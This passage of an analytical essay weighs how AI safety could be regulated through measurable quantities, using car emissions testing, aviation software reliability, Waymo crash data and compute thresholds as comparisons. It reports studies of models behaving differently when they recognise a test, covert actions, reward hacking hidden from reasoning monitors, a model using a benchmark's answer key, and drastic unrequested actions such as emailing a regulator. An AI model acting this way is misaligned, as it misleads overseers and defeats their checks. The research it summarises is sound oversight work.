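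This analysis shows what training can favour, but not how often real training favours it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on real training runs. Such measurements could settle some arguments that currently rest only on reasoning about incentives.

### Why a better average does not help

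Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give the gap a definition:

evaluation differential = rate under test − rate in ordinary use

In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the limit for ordinary use is 10%, so it appears to pass. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of ordinary use, far over the limit. For the worse of the two Volkswagens on Californian roads, the differential is about −1 to −2.5 grams per mile.

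They also prove that an overall average cannot reveal the differential. Suppose half the trials look like tests and half look like ordinary use. One model behaves well in every trial that looks like a test and in none of the others. A second model behaves well half the time in both settings. Both average 50%, however many trials the tester runs. To tell them apart, the tester has to present the same task in both settings and compare the results. This is impossible for some tasks, because they exist only as tests.

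The definition doesn't require anyone to decide what a model "knows". Vishwarupe and colleagues cite AISI research in which a model's tendency to flatter users changed by 24 percentage points on the grading scale, depending on whether the user phrased the input as a question. Such a gap can mislead a regulator even if the model does not detect that it is being tested.

### How often models recognise a test

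The answer depends heavily on what counts as recognition. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) applied three measures to OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Measure | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Its reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests | 0.018% |
| Its reasoning considers how overseers will judge it | 62% to 76% of alignment tests | 0.12% |
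| It classifies the transcript as a test when asked | 98.9% to 100% of all tests | 5.38% |

The model relied mainly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. Many of its false alarms in real use were understandable, since some users were testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic used a tool that puts this activity into words and found such signs in about 26% of problems from a standard programming benchmark, 16% of a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations.

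Unprompted remarks probably give a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it may suspect one without saying so. Direct questioning is closer to an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) standardises direct questioning with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. It collects the test transcripts separately from each model, so that no model judges another's style. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

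### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognition matters because models can behave differently when they think they are being tested. The most direct evidence comes from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They trained models not to take covert actions. The training worked in their tests, but it also made the models more aware of their situation. When the researchers then suppressed thoughts about being tested in the models' reasoning, covert actions increased, and when they introduced such thoughts, covert actions decreased.

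Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that part of the improvement came from the models' awareness of being tested, so the tests alone cannot establish that covert actions fell as much in ordinary use. Some of the improvement may still be real. Even after removing a model's suspicion that it is being tested, a test differs from ordinary use in many other ways.

Tests of ability can also become unreliable when a model recognizes them. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had inferred from the form of some questions that they came from BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark. The model then found the answer key and used it.

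*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make tests more realistic in Petri, a tool in which one AI model simulates a situation for another. At each step, the simulating model drafted several versions, revised them using criticism from a copy of the tested model, and kept the most realistic. The researchers then showed the tested model one simulated transcript and one real one and asked which looked more real. Picking the real transcript 50% of the time would mean that the model could not tell them apart.

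| Tested model | Simulation chosen as more real, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

If models were hiding bad behaviour in unrealistic tests, they should behave worse in realistic ones. Three of the four did, but GPT-5.5 behaved better. Much of its bad behaviour in the original tests consisted of drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. The original scenarios provoked these steps by combining documented wrongdoing with a blunt order to stand down and no human within reach. The realistic versions never produced that combination. An artificial test can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

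Ahlqvist and colleagues judge that current models rarely appear to game their tests. That is reassuring about today's scores, but a regulator would still need a way to notice if models started doing so more often. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside organisation has already declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

### Google's accidental penalty

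Developers could try to fix the problem by penalising a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating or a test. Google accidentally did something similar, and the result is a reason to avoid this approach.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of trouble. Google was also trying to discourage reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns reward without doing the task as intended. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, the penalty for shortcuts reached the written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an analysis of the run, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

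- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the model's solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who counted only the terms would have reported a large improvement. But as a rough estimate, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that number grew by the same 26%. The number it didn't mention would have risen roughly fourfold, from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

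A model can avoid a penalty on what it writes about shortcuts by no longer taking them or by no longer mentioning them, but it loses the reward they bring only if it stops taking them. Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The comparison doesn't show why the shortcuts became more common, since models often learn more of them as training goes on.

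A model's written reasoning can also become misleading when nobody penalises its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an experiment with openly available models that used a common training term to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour. The model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

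A law that capped the share of reasoning that mentions cheating or tests could recreate Google's accidental penalty, because companies would have a strong incentive to train their models to stop mentioning them. The share is useful for finding problems as long as companies are not required to lower it.

### The measurement trap

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that people who know how they will be assessed start to work toward the measure rather than its purpose. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that AI testing is especially vulnerable to this problem because the measurements influence the models they measure. Developers use benchmark scores to build and sell models, and the benchmarks feed back into training. Teachers who teach to the test have to study the exam and change their lessons, but a model can adapt to a benchmark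 through training without anyone understanding how.

Gasser and colleagues go too far when they write as if models adapted during the test. A model normally doesn't learn from a test unless somebody uses that test, or something like it, to train the model or to choose which version to release. People make those decisions, so a regulator could require companies not to use certain tests for either purpose.

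They also hold that every metric becomes less informative under enough optimization pressure. Grams per mile is a counterexample, or at least a very slow case. The European driving cycle did become less informative as carmakers tuned their cars to it, but road tests could measure by how much. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) find that AI scores can improve while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain. They warn that symptoms alone do not identify which mechanism made a score diverge from its target.

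Gasser and colleagues propose to govern the tests as well as the models. They want several metrics, each for one aspect of a system, and no combined score, because that would hide trade-offs. Independent reviewers with different incentives would regularly check whether each test still measures what it should. Every major test would expire on a set date unless someone validated it again.

Using several metrics helps only if they fail in different ways. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every kind of test that Williams and colleagues tried, so ten such tests might all share the flaw that the model can recognise them. Expiry dates are hard to set because a benchmark's age is a weak guide to whether it still works. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 benchmarks in which 54.5% of those over five years old, and 42.9% of those under two years old, no longer separated the best models well. An expiry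 date short enough to catch the newer group would deprive engineers of the stable target that a technology-forcing limit needs.

Regular review is the most promising of the three, provided that reviewers have an independent measurement to compare with the test. Gasser and colleagues also propose rules that specify how people make decisions and what counts as evidence of harm, rather than a fixed result. Such management-based rules may suit AI well, but they lack the falling limit.

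### How it differs from a defeat device

Gasser and colleagues draw the comparison with Volkswagen and note that a developer could deliberately build a model that behaves differently when tested. If nobody intended the difference, the model is less like a defeat device.

| | Volkswagen's software | A model that behaves differently under test |
|---|---|---|
| Who created the behaviour | Engineers wrote it | Training produced it, from rewards and data that developers chose |
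| Was it intended | Yes | Usually not, and the developer may not know about it |
| How investigators can find it | Compare laboratory and road, or read the code | Compare tests with ordinary use; internal signals give partial clues |
| Independent measurement | A portable analyser, in the same unit, on a rented car | No equivalent; the developer holds most records of use, and the graders are usually AI models |

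The difference in intent matters less when a rule is based on effects. The EU's Court of Justice defined a defeat device by its effect when it ruled on software that reduced exhaust treatment in cold weather. A rule for AI could likewise limit how much a model's behavior differs between testing and use, whether or not anyone intended the difference.

The behaviour is harder to find and repair in a model than in a car. Engineers who had Volkswagen's code could read its list of driving cycles and delete it. Nobody has a list of the cues that a model responds to, and a developer who retrains the model to remove the behaviour may only remove its visible signs. The most serious difference is the lack of an independent measurement, because a limit on the gap is of little use if only the developer can measure it.

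### Tests rebuilt from real use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed a procedure for building tests from past conversations, which is one way to get closer to a road test.

1. They take conversations that users had with an existing model and remove identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply.
3. AI graders look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds. The counts become a forecast.
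4. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.2 judged the rebuilt conversations almost as natural as real ones. On all three measures of recognition, the rates in the rebuilt conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

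The forecasts were useful but uneven. They correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time when its frequency changed by at least half, compared with 54% for tests made from prompts that had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

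Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A close match is harder to achieve for agents because their work depends on files and websites that keep changing. When OpenAI gave its simulator the original code and records of past tool use, another model could no longer distinguish simulated work from real work, and the simulation passed as real 49.5% of the time.

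These forecasts have a clear denominator, and anyone with the data can check them afterwards, so they are closer to an emissions figure than most alignment scores are. Their main weakness is that they cover only situations like those users have already created. They would probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations, or a failure that appears only when a model gains new capabilities.

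Unusual tasks are also hard to simulate realistically. Models could barely distinguish Souly's simulations of ordinary coding work from real sessions, and the best model was right 62% of the time. The same models still recognised the scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage research as tests. More detail cannot make a rare situation ordinary, although a model that met the same situation in real use might suspect a test there too.

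### Secret tests and internal signals

Keeping a test secret prevents its questions from leaking into training data, but it does not stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested. Leaks matter because a model may do well on questions it has already seen, and Gasser and colleagues point out that OpenAI found several benchmarks in GPT-4's training data. Two of the tests in Williams and colleagues' study were private, and GPT-5.2 identified them as tests as readily as the public ones. Similarly, a secret driving cycle would not stop a car from recognizing the test if the car still ran it on rollers.

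Reading a model's internals avoids relying on what the model writes. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they mentioned a real user or an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in the model's internal activity to get a direction, then measured how far the activity for other prompts lay along it. At the best point in each of six models, this signal correctly ranked a real prompt against a test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

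That is far from enough to certify that a model did not recognise a particular test. The signal also had almost no correlation with what the models wrote (never above 0.19), and at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, the models mentioned tests more often, so it has some influence on behaviour. The researchers did not measure whether it changed how safely the models behaved.

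*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports experiments in which the signals persisted after researchers rewrote the prompts. This addresses another possible objection, that the signals detect exam-like wording instead of anything resembling awareness. Even so, Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that an internal sign that a model recognises a test is not evidence that its behaviour changes. An outside inspector usually can't look for such signs in a leading company's model without the company's help.

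### Monitoring after release

Only monitoring after release measures ordinary use directly. Williams and colleagues have shown that a company can expose errors as large as their factor of 21 by applying the same graders before and after a launch. The company can also calculate a rate, since it knows how many conversations its users had.

Few others work this way. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release lagged well behind testing before release and lacked validated methods and even common terms. The graders are also limited because they often depend on the model's written reasoning to detect deceptive behaviour, and training can make that reasoning unreliable, as it did in Google's run. Cheng adds that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in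 its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

Rates also change as people use a model differently. For the typical behaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. A regulator would have to specify the period and the mix of users before it could compare a month's figure with a limit, much as road testers specify the route and the traffic.

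Outsiders can do part of the work without a company's records. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Using those conversations, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance but too weak to support an inspector's case against a company.

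## How many tests a rare failure needs

Even a test that matched ordinary use perfectly might be too short to catch the failures that matter most. A car emits pollutants on every mile, so the 11-mile Federal Test Procedure gives a usable figure. Frequent AI failures are also quick to measure. AISI needed only a few hundred runs to find that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in 29.2% of its simulations. But the worst failures, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, may be so rare that testers never see one.

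### The rule of three

A tester who runs 1,000 trials without a failure has learned something about the failure rate, and a short calculation gives the amount. Suppose that a model fails each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

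(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, n trials with no failures give a 95% upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing at least one failure would exceed 95%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

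For 1,000 clean trials the bound is 0.3%. If people use the model a billion times a day, that result is compatible with up to 3 million failures a day. Both the test size and the usage are realistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

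The same formula gives the number of clean trials that a target requires, n ≈ 3/p. For a model with a billion uses a day:

| Average number of failures tolerated | Failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 a day | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| 1 a year | 1 in 365 billion | 1.1 trillion |

In every row, if one failure in a given number of uses is tolerable, the tester needs three times that number of trials. To show before release that a model will fail no more than once a year, a company would have to simulate three years of worldwide use.

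Tightening a limit on an AI system's failure rate also takes more additional testing than tightening an emissions limit did for cars. EPA cut the nitrogen oxide limit from 3.1 to 0.07 grams per mile without lengthening the test drive. Cutting a permitted failure rate by the same proportion would require 44 times as many failure-free trials.

AI developers do have the advantage of running many copies of a model at once. A large company could probably manage 3 million short exchanges, but 3 million agent tasks like those in AISI's simulations would be much harder.

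### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Engineers who wrote software for aircraft had met this problem decades earlier. The usual requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

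In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long a test would take. They assumed a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. An engineer testing one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

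Debugging doesn't avoid this problem, because common faults show up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Engineers can fix each fault as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the trend. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. On that trend, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

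Littlewood and Strigini asked what a reasonable person should believe after a clean test. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failure should put its chance of surviving another s hours at

t/(t + s)

A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore justify a 50% chance of no failure in the next thousand hours, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of none in the next million. Anyone who wants to be confident of a million hours without a failure after a thousand-hour test must have been nearly that confident before the test.

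A developer's record might provide confidence earlier. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and we again start with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last ten models all met a demanding safety target would therefore have an 11/12 chance of meeting it with the next, and about an 8% chance of failing. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the new model is similar to the old ones.

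Neither pair of researchers denied that extremely reliable software can exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew how reliable the switches were from years of use, not from tests beforehand.

Regulators dealt with the problem in different ways. Under British nuclear guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection also needed a separate safety mechanism. Aviation authorities gave up on a numerical requirement for software errors and relied on good practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini thought provided far less assurance than was needed. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard for electronic safety systems recommends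 statistical testing, with the caveat that extreme reliability is hard to show that way.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that make few decisions. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test takes 16 days. This exception might cover a model that officials consulted once a month, but not a chatbot used a billion times a day.

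### The record of driverless cars

Crashes are much rarer than exhaust emissions, but a large fleet has enough of them to count. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. As a benchmark, they used human drivers' rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the cars must show with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | For injuries | For crashes |
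|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety before release by test driving alone.

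*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post by a co-author of a reply to Kalra and Paddock, objects that their calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would develop an autonomous vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence in its safety before it drives at all, so test driving should be judged by how much confidence it adds. The objection is fair, but the post accepts that strong safety claims remain hard to prove.

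By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The taxis also had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

These are the company's own calculations, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the only one of four cities where Waymo did worse than people. Waymo's own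 figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they include later years than the study and leave out crashes without injuries.

People can count crashes because a collision is a physical event with a time and a place. Federal rules require Waymo to report even minor ones, and the cars' sensors record them. Police reports provide a baseline for human drivers, although Waymo must adjust the injury figures for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the analysis.

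Crash rates depend on whether analysts count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 American drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. An analyst who compared Waymo's rate of crashed vehicles with the first figure would make the company look nearly twice as bad as it is.

The record still can't settle some important questions:

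- Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three over the same distance, so even a record of none would barely show that the cars were no worse.
- The figures combine many software versions, and good results from old versions don't prove that the newest one is safe.
- They cover city streets in places with little snow, and exclude freeways.

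In November 2026 California pulled Waymo's cars off freeways as an "imminent hazard" after repeated incidents in construction zones, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a crash rate would not have revealed the problem even if it had covered freeways.

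Waymo also collected most of this evidence after release, while carrying passengers. That may be acceptable when a single failure is a car crash, but it is much less acceptable when a single failure could harm thousands of people.

### Why AI trials are not independent

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and that they resemble later use. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so repeated tests are less informative than they look. Suppose a model passes 100 scenarios five times each. For 500 trials, the rule gives a bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. But if the scenario largely determines the result, the tester effectively has 100 trials and a bound of 3%.

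Shared flaws can also make failures cluster in time. With a billion uses a day, a failure rate of one in a million could mean a thousand scattered failures every day. It could also mean none for 999 days and a million on the next, when a news event leads many users to the same flaw. Human drivers make mistakes too, but they rarely all make the same one at the same time.

A second model can check the first, but how much this helps depends on how independent their errors are. If each misses one problem in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a million. Software engineers hoped for similar independence when they asked separate teams to write the same program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would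 predict.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so this happens even when the teams have no contact. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each of two models fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each model then fails on 1 input in 1,000, but both fail on 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Testing may not reveal that the assumption of independence was wrong. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, engineers could test for 100 years without seeing the joint failure that makes the system fail over 300 times as often as they think.

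Adversaries are a different problem because they choose the inputs. Someone who wants help with a crime will keep rewriting a request until it works, whereas a driver does not search the country for the one junction that confuses a car. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, random testing will almost never find it. An attacker who finds it can reuse it and publish it, and the safeguards may then fail for close to 100% of the people who copy it.

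Users also keep giving AI models new tasks and tools after testing. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that engineers had no way to convert a result from one environment to another. Developers keep changing the models too. After each repair, the count of clean trials should in principle start again, because a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any size. OpenAI made at least four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, so testers might not finish even a modest count before the next one.

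### Forecasting from near misses

Testers can learn more from each query than whether the model passed. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Their method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample of queries to forecast the highest one in a large sample.

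1. Take a sample of queries, for example 1,000, and estimate each one's elicitation probability.
2. Keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a curve that shows how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.
4. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected after release.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use for floods. If P is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, then

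−log P = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 1 in 10^6, and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The curve takes off another third for each further factor of ten, which gives about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A behaviour that looked negligible in the small sample would be a practical danger in the large one.

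Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, this fell to 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten.

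That is useful for deciding where to look, but too rough for a legal limit. The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same mix as the tested ones and that no adversaries adapt. The largest gap the researchers tested was a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. They expect the curve to extend that far, but checking would require the enormous test the method is meant to avoid.

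This works only if some prompts come close to triggering the failure. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular phrase, its elicitation probability may be practically zero on all other prompts, and the ten highest values would not reveal the danger.

### Estimating a rare output from the model itself

Researchers can also use their access to a model to estimate probabilities that are far too small to sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the task as estimating

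Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

Here D is a precise description of the possible inputs, M is the model, and C is a rule that marks an output as bad (1) or acceptable (0). If testers draw far fewer samples than they need, they will almost always see zero failures, whether the true rate is 1 in 10^10 or 1 in 10^20.

Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method for estimating how often small language models produce a rare bad output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the bad output likely, tests those heavily, and corrects for how rare they are. Suppose that failures occur only when a prompt contains a certain word, and that one prompt in 100,000 contains it. If 20 of 1,000 prompts with the word fail, the overall rate is 2% of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 5 million, and the tester needs only 1,000 trials to estimate it. The other kind fits a probability distribution to the model's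 internal activity on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often that distribution would produce the bad output. Both kinds beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better than the other.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) takes on probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by splitting a rare event into a chain of less rare ones:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × P(level 3, given level 2) × …

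Each level is a higher score on some measure of closeness to failure. If a tenth of inputs reach each level from the one below, nine levels give a probability of 1 in a billion. With 1,000 inputs per level, that would take 9,000 trials instead of 3 billion. The paper also introduces a way to grade such estimates, because underestimating the probability misses real failures and overestimating it raises false alarms.

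These methods need a formal description of the inputs, which nobody has for the requests of a billion users. Importance sampling also underestimates the failure rate if its search overlooks a whole class of bad inputs, and splitting can miss failures unless it has a score that rises gradually as inputs get closer to failure. Both papers study the probability that a model picks one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output. A computer can instantly check whether the model picked that token, but deciding whether a long answer would help someone build a weapon takes judgement.

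### What a proof could guarantee

A proof could avoid sampling. Suppose one unit in a neural network computes 2a − 3b, where a and b always lie between 0 and 1. Its output must then lie between −3 and 2. If researchers compute such ranges layer by layer, they get a bound on the final output for every permitted input, including any an adversary might choose.

However, the ranges tend to widen. If a later unit receives the same quantity, between 0 and 1, by two routes and subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But a calculation that tracks only the ranges treats the two inputs as unrelated and gives −1 to 1. After many layers, the bound may be true but too wide to rule anything out.

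Littlewood and Strigini noted that people and programs make mistakes in proofs about software, but expected better techniques to reduce this greatly. They thought it a more fundamental problem that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. To prove that a language model never deceives the user, someone would first have to define "deceives the user" mathematically.

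Proofs look more practical for the ordinary software around a model. A developer could route an agent's payments through a short program that rejects anything above £100, and prove that program correct. The limit would hold whatever the model did, if the agent had no other way to pay. Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommended putting safety functions in separate, simple subsystems, so that nobody has to rely on complex software being almost perfect. Such a guarantee limits one kind of harm but, like other safeguards, doesn't measure alignment.

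## Compute, pretraining loss and capability scores as regulated quantities

Regulators who cannot count an AI model's rare failures before release could instead limit training compute, pretraining loss or capability scores, which are easier to measure. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. A capability score summarises how well a finished model does on a set of tasks. Developers already calculate all three, so regulators would not have to invent a new measurement.

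### Counting operations

Engineers can calculate training compute in two ways. One starts from the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For each token of text, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those are included in the parameter count for this calculation.

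The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × top speed of each chip × share of top speed achieved × time

Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second. If they run at 40% of top speed for 87 days, they also perform about 6 × 10^25 operations. An inspector with the data centre's records could use one figure to check the other, much as a regulator can calculate a power plant's carbon dioxide from the fuel it burns.

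Compute therefore does well on the first two requirements for a regulatory metric, which are a defined quantity and a measurement procedure that gives the same answer whoever uses it. Lawyers would still have to decide whether to count the compute used for failed trial runs, or by another model to generate some of the training data. The second choice matters because a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, giving it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the operations.

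Current laws use training compute as a trigger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier models applies above 10^26. Developers of models above these thresholds have extra duties, but neither law caps the compute they can use. Compute is easier to use as a trigger than as a limit, because a trigger only has to identify the models that deserve attention.

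In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, in many cases far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A duty that applied only to individual models above 10^26 would therefore have missed most of a leading company's releases that year.

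McCandlish added that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. This is relevant to the fourth requirement, a check in ordinary use. Anyone could rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, but using a finished model doesn't reveal how many operations went into it, so outsiders have to estimate the number or ask the company.

### Why laws built on proxies misfire

A law based on compute rests on the assumption that models trained with more operations are more dangerous. A similar assumption failed in car taxation. From 1921 Britain taxed cars by horsepower, which officials calculated from the number and width of the cylinders instead of measuring the engine's power. Carmakers responded with narrow cylinders and long piston strokes, which gave more power for the same tax. As a result, the tax matched engine power less closely, even though officials measured the cylinders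 correctly.

Companies could exploit a compute threshold in the same way, by stopping just short of it. Compute also becomes a weaker proxy when nobody is trying to avoid the threshold, because developers learn to get more from each operation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made compute 12 times as effective, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as effective. If the two gains multiply, one operation in 2025 was as effective as about 44 in 2019.

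On those figures, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations in 2025 would have needed about 4.4 × 10^27 with the methods of 2019. The experiment used at most 10^19 operations per model, a ten-millionth of the legal threshold, so its result is only a rough guide to frontier training. Even so, a fixed compute threshold allows more capable models every year. A limit of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile does not loosen in this way, because the amount in a gram does not change.

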